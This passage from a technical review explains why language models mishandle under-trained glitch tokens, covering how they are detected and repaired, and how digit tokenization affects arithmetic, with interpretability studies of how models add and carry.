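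$$e_w^{(T)}=(1-\eta\lambda)^T e_w^{(0)}.$$

For example, with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.0003 and a decay strength $\lambda$ of 0.1, the embedding shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps.

The unembedding row $u_w$ changes even if the token never occurs, because every prediction includes a probability for it. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial u_w}=(p_w-\mathbb 1[w=y])\,n,$$

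where $n$ is the vector that the unembedding receives, and the bracket is 1 if $w$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. For an unseen token it is always 0, so each step of gradient descent pushes $u_w$ away from $n$. All unseen tokens get similar pushes, and their rows end up pointing in a similar direction that gives them very low logits.

In a tied model, the embedding receives these updates too, so an unseen token need not have a short vector. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, which may be why Rumbelow and Watkins's first guess was wrong.

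### How Land and Bartolo detect under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo first convert each token to text and tokenize that text again. If this doesn't return the original token, no ordinary text can produce that token, and they set it aside as unreachable. They also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character, because these are hard to put in a prompt.

They then rank the remaining tokens by an indicator computed from the weights. For untied models, this is the length of the embedding, $\lVert e_w\rVert$, and the shortest embeddings are the most suspicious. For tied models, they take a set $R$ of tokens that they know to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and average their rows:

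$$u_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}u_i,\qquad C_w=1-\frac{u_w\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_w\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

A small cosine distance $C_w$ means the token's row points in nearly the same direction as those of the unused tokens. Like other cosines between unembedding rows, this distance changes if we center the matrix. Land and Bartolo tried centering on seven models and found no consistent improvement, although in Gemma 2B it raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310.

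Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts that make repetition very likely, such as one that shows a device echoing the token many times. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on all three prompts.

| Model | Embeddings | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
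| GPT-J 6B | Untied | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Untied | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Untied | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | Untied | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | Untied | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Untied | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Tied | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |

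The two Gemma models share a tokenizer, but the smaller one has four times as many confirmed glitch tokens, so the tokenizer alone doesn't determine the number.

The indicators correlated strongly with token counts from OLMo's training data, which its developers supplied, across the full range from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens in OLMo and confirmed 191 as glitch tokens. More than 90% of these were among the 2% of tokens that the indicators ranked as most suspicious.

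Embedding length is a less informative sign of under-training if the developers didn't apply weight decay to unused embeddings. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo would have needed the unembedding to find its under-trained tokens. In Pythia, weight decay affected only the embeddings in use at each step. The lengths of unused embeddings therefore stayed well above zero, though they were still short enough to detect.

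*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) provides a check that doesn't require training data. Thirteen of the 256 possible bytes can't occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, so their tokens should be untrained. Among the high bytes (128 to 255) in four models, exactly these 13 had embeddings far shorter than those of ordinary tokens.

### Under-trained tokens, fragments and rare tokens

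A failure to repeat a token doesn't show that it is under-trained. A fragment such as "ysics" can be familiar to the model as part of longer words, even though it never stands alone in normal text. When asked to repeat "ysics", ChatGPT answered "physics", which suggests that the token's vector carries the right information and that the request is unusual. The answer "distribute", however, has no apparent connection with " SolidGoldMagikarp". " TheNitrome" is also a fragment, but the model has rarely seen it in any context.

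Broader tests find many more glitch tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, counted a token as a glitch if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. One of their examples is "wurden", a common German verb form that Llama 2 13B repeated as "werden". Across seven models, the tokens they identified made up more than 2% of the text in popular chat datasets. Llama 2 7B's glitch tokens occurred over three million times in one dataset, which means that many of them can't have been rare in its training data.

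The wording of the test also matters. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) counted 6,425 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using a single request to repeat each token. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in the base model. They tested only 639 tokens, but their prompts also gave the model many examples to copy.

A token can be rare but still occur often enough for the model to learn it, and there is no sharp boundary between rare and under-trained tokens. Embedding length is only a rough guide to frequency. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* reports that in Qwen3.8-27B, the median length rises from 0.78 for very rare tokens to 1.11 for fairly common ones, then falls to 1.05 for the most common.

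Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, counted tokens in Wikipedia text and found that the shortest embeddings in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro belong to frequent tokens. Quemy also compared the embeddings of two small Pythia models with their values before training. The shortest tenth of the embeddings had changed as much as the rest, so most of those tokens had received some training.

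### How short embeddings distort other measurements

A few embeddings with small norms can change a result about the whole vocabulary. The intrinsic dimension of an embedding table is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby embeddings vary. Researchers estimate it by comparing each token's distances to its nearest neighbors, and more similar distances give a higher estimate.

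In high dimensions, two ordinary embeddings of length $\rho$ are often nearly at right angles, which puts them about $\sqrt2\,\rho$ apart. An embedding close to zero is only about $\rho$ from each of them. These near-zero embeddings therefore become the nearest neighbors of most tokens, at almost equal distances, and raise the estimate.

An earlier study had reported that the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's embeddings grows with model size. Quemy reproduced this result, with estimates of 27 for the 160-million-parameter model and 122 for the 12-billion-parameter model. After removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings, Quemy got only 10 to 17 across all sizes. Removing a random tenth from four of the models slightly raised the estimates. Scaling every embedding to the same length, without removing any, also gave 10 to 17. The apparent growth came mostly from the short embeddings and the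 use of ordinary distance.

Tokens with these short embeddings overlap with glitch tokens but are a much larger group. All 36 tokens that Land and Bartolo's method confirmed in Pythia 6.9B had embeddings in the shortest tenth, but so did thousands of others. In GPT-2, where the input and output embeddings are tied, the shortest tenth contained 50 of 97 confirmed tokens.

### Unusual activity inside the model

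Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens tend to cluster in the embedding space, and used this to search for more of them. But clustering found far fewer than two other methods when Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, used each method to select 1,000 suspicious tokens in each of ten models. On average, the clustering method found 41 glitch tokens and Land and Bartolo's indicators found 554. Wu and colleagues' own method, which looks for tokens that make the model's next prediction very uncertain, found 612.

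Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2's internal activity on prompts with the 6,425 tokens it couldn't repeat and on an equal number of prompts with tokens it could repeat. The two groups had different distributions of attention weights. MLP activity clustered tightly for normal tokens and was widely scattered for glitch tokens. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, near the output, and Qwen and Mistral models showed similar differences.

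This pattern could come from a particular process that glitch tokens trigger inside the model, or just from an unfamiliar input vector. For example, the first block of a Llama-type model divides each embedding by its root mean square, which turns a trained embedding (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13) and an untrained one (0.04, −0.03) into (1.13, −0.85). The untrained vector is now as long as the trained one, but its direction has no learned meaning. (Normalization also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, which weakens this effect for the very shortest vectors.) Because the original embedding is so short, the block's output then dominates the hidden state, and later layers receive a state unlike any they normally process.

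The large differences near the output may also result from the failure. Those layers prepare the answer, which is wrong for the tokens the model can't repeat and correct for the ones it can. Zhang and colleagues compared only these two groups. A useful control would be to replace an ordinary word's embedding with a random vector of the same length as a glitch token's embedding. If attention and MLP activity changed in the same way, there would be no reason to assume a special process.

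### What repairs show about the cause

If the problem starts with the input vector, the model should handle the same text better when other, well-trained vectors represent it. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models by replacing each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model's weights. It compared this approach with three earlier methods that do change the model.

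| What the repair changes | Average share of glitch tokens repaired |
|---|---|
| MLP activity in later layers (GlitchProber) | 24.6% |
| The token's embedding (GlitchEdit) | 58.4% |
| Extra trained weights in the MLPs (GlitchCleaner) | 70.7% |
| The tokens that encode the string (GlitchPatch) | 85.1% |

A glitch token here is one that the model fails to repeat, spell or measure. Splitting a string could make spelling and counting easier even if its original vector was fine. But GlitchPatch also repaired 82% of tokens that had failed the repetition test, and in passages containing glitch tokens, it reduced the model's average loss on the next 32 tokens by 3.8%.

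The 85% result depends on finding a good split for each token, which Tang and colleagues searched for and checked with separate prompts before using. Undoing only the last merge repaired 38–44% of glitch tokens in three models. An unfamiliar split can even cause the problem. When the researchers deleted the merge that creates the glitch token "rastructure" in Qwen3.8-27B, the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure" as one token and split it into three. The model then failed the test on "Infrastructure", which it had handled correctly before.

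GlitchEdit's result points in the same direction. Mixing a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens is often enough on its own to repair it. GlitchCleaner's success is consistent with this, because extra weights in the MLPs can learn to compensate for a bad input. Together, the repairs favor the explanation that ordinary parts of the model are processing a poor embedding. A stricter test would freeze everything except a glitch token's embedding, train that embedding on text containing the token, and check whether the failures and the unusual activity both disappear.

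A poor vector can still carry some meaning. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a single glitch token that names an icon library. A model described it as a game about building forts, so the vector seems to carry part of the meaning. When given the name with a space in the middle, the same model described the icon library.

Some failures come from the output instead. To produce a token, the model has to give it a high logit, which an untrained unembedding row prevents. Land and Bartolo found an extreme case in Jamba, whose start-of-text token appears throughout training as an input but never as a target. The token's highest probability in their test was about 0.00000001. Their prompts require the model to produce the token itself, so a token can fail their test even if the model handles it correctly as an input. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting any output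 that spells the string correctly.

### Current models and tokenizers

Glitch tokens are still common in 2026. Tang and colleagues tested ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, and in each one between 12% and 20% of the vocabulary failed at least one of their three tests. They also cite user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

Most of these failures probably don't come from completely untrained embeddings. In Qwen3.8-27B, 29,451 tokens failed at least one test and 16,884 failed the repetition test. Quemy found only 3,924 embeddings in that model shorter than half the median length. Even if all of those tokens failed, they would account for less than a quarter of the repetition failures. In Gemma 4 31B, 21,740 tokens failed the repetition test, but the model's design gives every embedding the same length, so length can't be used to identify under-trained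 tokens.

Newer ways of building tokenizers can reduce the number of under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers for Indian languages that share the first 90% of their vocabulary. One fills the rest with ordinary word pieces and the other with multi-word phrases. When small Llama models were trained with each, the one with phrases had far fewer tokens whose vectors resembled those of unused tokens. This comparison covers only the first half of Land and Bartolo's method and leaves out the test of the model's behavior. *From Where Words Come* (2026) applies both halves to tokenizers for code that take into account which source each string comes from. Such tokenizers address cases like one Land and Bartolo found in StarCoder2, where a single document had produced several long, useless tokens.

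Adding tokens to an existing model can create new glitch tokens. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) added Estonian tokens to Llama 3.2 3B, either by taking them from a separately built Estonian tokenizer or by continuing the original tokenizer's merges on Estonian text, and then trained the model further on Estonian and English. The first method left more of the new tokens under-trained. Many of its tokens rarely occurred in the combined tokenizer's output, and weight decay pulled their embeddings towards zero.

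## Addition when numbers are split into different tokens

Most models see their number tokens often enough in training to learn good vectors for them, but where the tokenizer splits a number can still cause errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer split longer numbers into groups of three from the left. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) added commas so that the tokenizer grouped digits from the right, as people do. They tested both groupings on 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, after showing the models eight solved examples. Grouping from the right raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

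| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| From the right | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

GPT-3.5 did about as well with spaces, periods or dollar signs in place of the commas, so the commas themselves weren't the reason. Accuracy didn't recover when Singh and Strouse added spaces around the plus and equals signs, or used separators that kept the grouping from the left. This suggests that the improvement didn't come from extra tokens giving the model more steps in which to compute. Accuracy did recover when the model first rewrote the problem with grouping from the right. Using that grouping only in the answer helped much less.

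To study the errors, they gave GPT-3.5 another 1,300 sums. On 900 of them, the answer had as many digits as one of the two numbers, and the model made 56 mistakes with grouping from the left. On the other 400, the answer was longer than both numbers, and accuracy fell to 8.25%. In nearly all of these failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong.

The table helps explain why the fourth digit is difficult. With grouping from the left, the first tokens add up to 1182, and a carry from the next pair makes this 1183. The first token of the answer holds only 118, so the 3 starts the second token, followed by two digits from the next pair. With grouping from the right, each token of the answer depends only on the two tokens in the same place and a possible carry.

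It seems to matter less when the two numbers' tokens don't line up. In 600 of the 900 easier sums, the numbers had different lengths, so their tokens stood for different place values. Even if all 56 mistakes were in this group, GPT-3.5 got more than 90% of the group's sums right.

The number of carries had no clear effect on accuracy, but most of the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of an output token, where the model needs a carry from digits it has not yet produced.

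Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same problem. In GPT-4, it became weaker in June 2023 and stronger again in the Turbo version. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that long sums were still difficult for Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A common error was shifting one of the numbers by one or more places. For some models, these errors became more and less frequent at regular intervals as the numbers got longer. Three-digit tokens could cause this pattern, because grouping digits from the left leaves a single digit at the end of numbers with 7, 10 or 13 digits.

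### Three accounts of how models add

Interpretability researchers have given three different descriptions of how models add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, all of which have tokens for multi-digit numbers. They chose short problems, such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number, including the answer, was a single token.

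In Llama 3 8B, patching showed that a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. The researchers kept only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLPs and replaced the others with their average values. The circuit still accounted for most of the model's performance.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem and raise the logits of answers that fit it. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. The neurons' contributions to a logit add up, as in direct logit attribution. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logits of numbers between 150 and 180, another adds 1 to those of numbers that end in 8, and a third adds 1 to those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The logit of 158 then rises by 3, and no other number's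 logit rises by more than 2.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such heuristic. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. When the model got an answer wrong, the relevant neurons were usually present but contributed too little to the correct logit.

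This finding depends partly on the tokenizer. Nikankin and colleagues used the logit lens to check which answers a neuron promotes, and this works because each answer is a single token. They acknowledge that studying a model with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) also relies on whole-number tokens. It restricts its main tests to sums between 200 and 999 and takes the first token after the prompt as the complete answer.

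Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked at how models represent numbers rather than how they add them. They compared Llama 3 8B, with its three-digit tokens, and Mistral 7B, with its single-digit tokens. For each digit $t$ of a number, they trained a probe with two outputs,

$$P h\approx\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right),$$

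which places the ten digits around a circle. This is related to the Fourier and helix accounts of addition, which also use periodic functions. On numbers up to 2,000 that the probes had not seen, they recovered every digit in 91% of cases for Llama 3 and 92% for Mistral. A single circle for the whole number worked in less than 1% of cases.

Accuracy was usually no higher than 20% with other bases, although base 5 did better. Small bases are at a disadvantage because numbers have more digits in them, and every digit has to be right. But numbers up to 2,000 need at most four digits in bases 10 to 12 and three in bases 13 and 14, so the number of digits can't explain why base 10 did better than bases 11 to 14.

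For Llama 3, digit-wise encoding means that the model has learned which digits a token such as 347 contains. For Mistral, it means that the hidden state at the last digit also contains information about the earlier ones. Because both models encode numbers this way, the encoding is unlikely to be specific to one tokenizer.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 uses these circles. They reversed the sign of the two probe directions, which moves a digit to the opposite side of its circle and adds 5 to it, dropping any carry. For example, editing the tens digit of 375 in the prompt "375 + 0 =" should make the model answer 325. Across all numbers up to 999, the model gave exactly the intended answer in 10–15% of cases and a close one in about half. Edits based on a linear probe for the number's value succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably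 has other information about the number too.

Errors also tended to affect individual digits. When Llama 3 added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. An error of exactly 100 is more likely if the model gets one digit wrong than if it estimates the total imprecisely.

The third account, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a network of more interpretable features and traced how those features led to an answer. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorized rule that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct answer for the two paths to give 95, and the model doesn't need to carry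 the 1 as a separate step. The trace ends in a single output for 95, so Claude apparently produces both digits at once.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also appeared outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the feature helped produce the final digit of 1995. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the year to 1998. This supports the claim that Claude uses the rule. However, the network of features only approximates the original model, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

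These accounts are largely compatible. A model could store numbers digit by digit, as Levy and Geva describe, and add them using many simple rules. Claude's estimate resembles Nikankin's neurons for ranges of results, and its rule for the last digit resembles the neurons for remainders. The accounts disagree about how the computation is organized, since Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Lindsey and colleagues found two paths with different tasks. Researchers traced the computation only in models that produce the whole answer in one pass, so this work doesn't show how a model adds when it has to produce one digit at a time.

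### Circuits for hundreds, tens and units

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that the process is more orderly, with separate groups of neurons computing the hundreds, tens and units. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which have multi-digit tokens, and repeated part of the analysis on Gemma 2 9B, which has single-digit tokens.

To find the neurons for the units, they sorted 1,000 additions by their pair of units digits. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both belong to the class for 7 and 1. They then computed a Fisher score for each neuron $i$ and digit position $d$,

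$$F_{i,d}=\frac{\sum_c N_c\,(\mu_{i,c}-\mu_i)^2}{\sum_c N_c\,\sigma_{i,c}^2},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of additions in class $c$, $\mu_{i,c}$ and $\sigma_{i,c}^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that class, and $\mu_i$ is its overall mean. The score is high if the neuron's activation differs between classes but changes little within them.

None of the additions had a carry, which leaves 55 possible pairs of units digits. With 1,000 additions, a neuron unrelated to the units would score about 0.06 by chance. The researchers tried cutoffs from 0.4 to 1.0, which should have let few neurons qualify by accident. They looked only at layers after information about the two numbers had reached the last position.

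For the causal test, the researchers ran the model on one sum, saved a circuit's activations, and copied them into the model's run on another sum. Suppose the model is adding 347 + 231 = 578 and receives the units circuit's activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should change to 573, which is the answer to neither sum. The flip rate is the share of 200 pairs of sums in which the model switched to exactly the predicted answer.

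| Model | Addition: units | Tens | Hundreds | Subtraction: units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

In these tests, the two problems had the same first number. The rates were similar when the problems shared the second number instead. All these rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers report results at the cutoff that worked best for each circuit.

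A mixed answer such as 573 is good evidence that the model can change one digit independently of the others, but the separation isn't complete. Patching the units circuit in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 31 percentage points, but it also raised the probability of the answer with both its units and tens digits from the other sum by 11 points. In the 70-billion-parameter model, most patches didn't change the answer as intended.

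The circuits are also very large. For addition in Llama 3 8B, they contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Nikankin's group chose the neurons with the largest effect on the answer, while the digit circuits consist of neurons with high Fisher scores. A high score shows only that a neuron's activation depends on a particular pair of digits, so many neurons could belong to a digit circuit without contributing much to the answer.

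Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be parts of the digit circuits. Among the highest-scoring neurons, they found one in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999 and one in the units circuit that responds to even results. This explanation fits only some of Nikankin's neurons. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 depends on both the hundreds and the tens, so it doesn't belong naturally to either circuit. Claude's estimate of "near 92" also combines information from both digits.

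As in the Othello experiments, the labels affect what researchers find. If they sort sums by the digits in one place, they will find neurons that depend on those digits, while plotting activations against the full numbers makes it easier to notice neurons that respond to ranges. Training a classifier to predict each neuron's activation from both patterns would show which describes the neuron better.

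Sums with carries are harder to explain with independent circuits. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers copied the tens circuit from 347 + 482 = 829 into 347 + 231 = 578. The tens digits in the first sum, 4 and 8, add up to 12, so a circuit that also controlled the carry would change the answer to 628. Instead, the model's probability shifted mainly to 528, which has the new tens digit but the original hundreds digit. Some other part of the model must therefore handle most of the carry.

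### One pathway or three

*Modular Arithmetic* states in its abstract that digit circuits exist regardless of the tokenizer. A later paper by the same group, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, cites it as evidence that models with multi-digit tokens develop three pathways, while models with single-digit tokens develop only one. The Gemma 2 9B results in an appendix to the first paper don't quite match either description.

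When Gemma produces the first digit of the answer, 70–90% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers qualify for the hundreds circuit. A tens circuit is also large in layers 28 to 31 but shrinks sharply afterwards, and there is no units circuit. Gemma therefore has one dominant circuit for the digit it is about to produce and a temporary one for the next digit. The abstract is right that position-specific processing also occurs in a model with single-digit tokens, but Gemma doesn't have the same three circuits as Llama 3. "Only one" fairly describes the dominant circuit but leaves out the tens circuit.

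Copying the hundreds circuit between sums changed Gemma's first digit almost every time, but this is weak evidence because the patch replaced most of the neurons. The tens circuit gives a more useful comparison. *The Lookahead Limitation* repeated the carry test used on Llama 3, copying the tens circuit from sums such as 347 + 482 into sums such as 347 + 231. The probability of the original first digit (5 here) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher (6) rose by 48.8 points. The patch can't simply have copied the other sum's answer, since 829 begins with an 8.

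The neurons that researchers identify as a tens circuit have different effects in Llama 3 and Gemma. In Llama 3, they mainly control the tens digit of a three-digit answer. In Gemma, they help determine whether to add 1 to the hundreds, because the model produces the tens digit later. Treating them as the same circuit just because the same digits activate them would be misleading.

The evidence on single-digit tokens comes from one model and one position. Baeumel and colleagues could append the 5 to "347 + 231 =" and repeat the analysis when Gemma produces the 7. If the neurons that responded to the hundreds then responded to the tens, it would be more accurate to call them a circuit for the current digit. Testing Mistral or Qwen 2 would show whether the pattern depends on single-digit tokens or is specific to Gemma.

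### Looking one digit ahead

A model that writes numbers from left to right has to know about a carry before it has written the digits that cause it. "The Lookahead Limitation" proposes that models consider only the next column. If the digits in that column of $k$ numbers add up to $t$, the carry is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{t+c}{10}\right\rfloor,$$

where $c$ is the carry from the column after it and the brackets mean rounding down. A model that looks one digit ahead knows $t$ but not $c$. For 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so the carry into the hundreds is 1 whatever the units are. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, and the carry is 1 only because the units add up to 12. The paper assumes that in such cases the model guesses.

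On that assumption, the paper predicts that models will get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums of two numbers and 87.8% of sums of four. This treats every possible column total as equally likely. But 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the model would have to guess in 10% of cases and would be right in 95% overall. More generally, for up to ten numbers, the carry is uncertain in a share $(k-1)/10$ of cases, which gives an accuracy of

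$$1-\frac{k-1}{20}.$$

This is 85% for four numbers and 55% for ten.

On sums of two three-digit numbers without a solved example, Gemma 2 2B got 92.2% of first digits right, Mistral 7B got 94.0% and Gemma 2 9B got 98.8%. The first two results fit the corrected prediction of 95%. Gemma 2 9B did better than the heuristic allows, since even choosing the more likely carry every time would give only 95.5%, so it probably also uses some information about the units.

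Separate tests support the idea that these models rely mainly on the next column to predict a carry. Mistral and the Gemma models did well when the tens alone determined the carry and poorly when the tens added up to 9, although Gemma 2 9B again did better than expected on some of these sums. Accuracy also fell as the sums included more numbers, roughly as the heuristic predicts. With eight or more numbers, the models did worse than predicted, so limited lookahead doesn't explain all their errors.

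Probes gave similar results. While Mistral and Gemma 2 9B were producing the hundreds digit, a linear probe identified the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time at every layer, though it did notably better on the tens digit. In Llama 3, probes identified all three digits with high accuracy, as we would expect from a model that has to produce them together.

The researchers tested lookahead in Llama 3 with six-digit numbers because they needed answers longer than one token. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, the model first has to produce 223. The final 3 in that token depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, two digits beyond the end of the token. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply for sums of this kind, but not when the carry came directly from the hundreds. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 showed the same pattern.

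The paper concludes that the heuristic limits sums of many numbers in all the models, whatever their tokenizer. For Llama 3, the evidence shows only that the model looks one digit past the end of a token when it adds two long numbers. Llama 3 also got worse at adding long lists of three-digit numbers, but the heuristic can't directly explain those errors if the answer fits into one token, because the model doesn't have to look ahead to a later one.

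Lookahead past the end of a token may also explain why GPT-3.5's off-by-one errors were concentrated in the last digit of a token. In the newer models that *AI-rithmetic* tested, the two main types of error were shifted numbers and mistakes on borderline carries, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. Together they made up 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results largely fit a model in which each of a sum's $n$ borderline carries goes wrong independently with probability $p$, so the whole sum is right with probability $(1-p)^n$. With an error rate of 2%, a sum with ten borderline carries would be right 82% of the time.

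Models can represent carries more explicitly. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies sums of several numbers, hidden states group by answer digit, and within each group by incoming carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. Each space has its own position, which the model uses to represent the carry into the next digit. The paper attributes the lack of a systematic carry procedure in large pretrained models to training data that never required one.

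### Varying the input and output tokens separately

In a 2026 experiment, Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers with a sum of at most 999. They trained four versions, one for each combination of digits or whole numbers as input and output.

They expected the tokenization of the output to matter more. A model that answers 578 as one token receives a single training signal for the whole number. The loss is $-\log p(578)$, which doesn't distinguish an answer of 579, with two correct digits, from an answer of 123. A model that answers in digits gets a separate signal for each digit. Random guessing succeeds once in a thousand attempts either way, but the digit model can learn one part of the answer at a time.

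The main experiment reversed the digits of each number, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. In this order, the model produces the units first and never needs a carry from digits it hasn't reached. The researchers also trained models with the usual order. Each model had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. For the main experiment, they trained 720 models, with ten random starting points and 18 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each version.

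The models that answered in digits learned quickly and reliably, while those that answered in whole numbers often didn't converge. Models with the same output tokens had similar training curves, even if their input tokens differed. For probing, the researchers chose the best five saved models of each version in the reversed order and the best four in the usual order. The table shows the average accuracy of these models.

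| Input | Output | Accuracy, reversed order | Accuracy, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | 89.9% |

In the usual order, these results also divide clearly by output format. In the reversed order they don't, because a model with digits as input and whole numbers as output did as well as one with whole numbers as input and digits as output, and only the model with whole numbers for both did much worse. The input format therefore also affects accuracy, at least among models that output whole numbers.

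The last row gives some idea of the random variation. When the input and output numbers are kept whole as single tokens, reversing the digits only renames the tokens, so the model has the same task in both columns. The difference of almost five percentage points must come from the training runs and how the researchers selected them.

### Which digits the probes could decode

Baeumel and colleagues also tested what the models represent at "=", just before they answer. They propose that a model computes what its next output token requires and has no direct incentive to compute more. If so, in the reversed order, a model that outputs one digit per token should represent only the units digit at "=", while a model that outputs the whole number as one token should represent all three digits.

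Linear probes mostly confirmed this. When the model output the answer as a single token, the probes could decode all three digits by the last layer. When it output the answer one digit at a time, they could decode only the first digit, and their accuracy on the other two stayed near the chance level of 10%. The result was the same for both kinds of input.

In the usual order, the model has to compute whether the tens produce a carry before it can output the hundreds digit. The later digits should therefore become easier to decode, although the model still receives no training signal for them at this position. The table gives the probes' accuracy in the last layer for the models that answered in digits.

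| Input | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, usual order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

Both versions represented more about the later digits when the task required it, and more about the next digit than the one after, which resembles the large models' one-digit lookahead. But the probe identified the second digit more than twice as often when the input was whole numbers, even though both versions answered every test sum correctly. The paper's claim that the output determines what a model represents holds well for the reversed order but much less well for the usual one.

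The model may have had the information it needed despite the low score of 29%. To produce the first digit, it only has to know whether there is a carry, not whether the next digit is a 7 or an 8. A probe trained to predict the carry would test the hypothesis more directly.

The type of probe also affected the results. In the models with whole numbers as both input and output, a linear probe had trouble decoding the units digit, but a nonlinear probe did better. Circular probes like Levy and Geva's failed to find the digits in these models, although the models got most sums right. A researcher using only circular probes could have concluded that the models didn't represent the digits. In another version, the nonlinear probe appeared to find later digits in the middle layers but not in the last one. Baeumel and colleagues think the probe was partly doing the addition itself.

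The experiment is a controlled test of output tokens, but it covers only tiny models and sums with up to three digits. The researchers didn't patch the hidden states, so we don't know whether the models use the digits the probes decoded. The models also learned only from the tokens of the correct answer. Training that rewards a complete solution, or lets a model write out intermediate steps, could reduce the tokenizer's effect.

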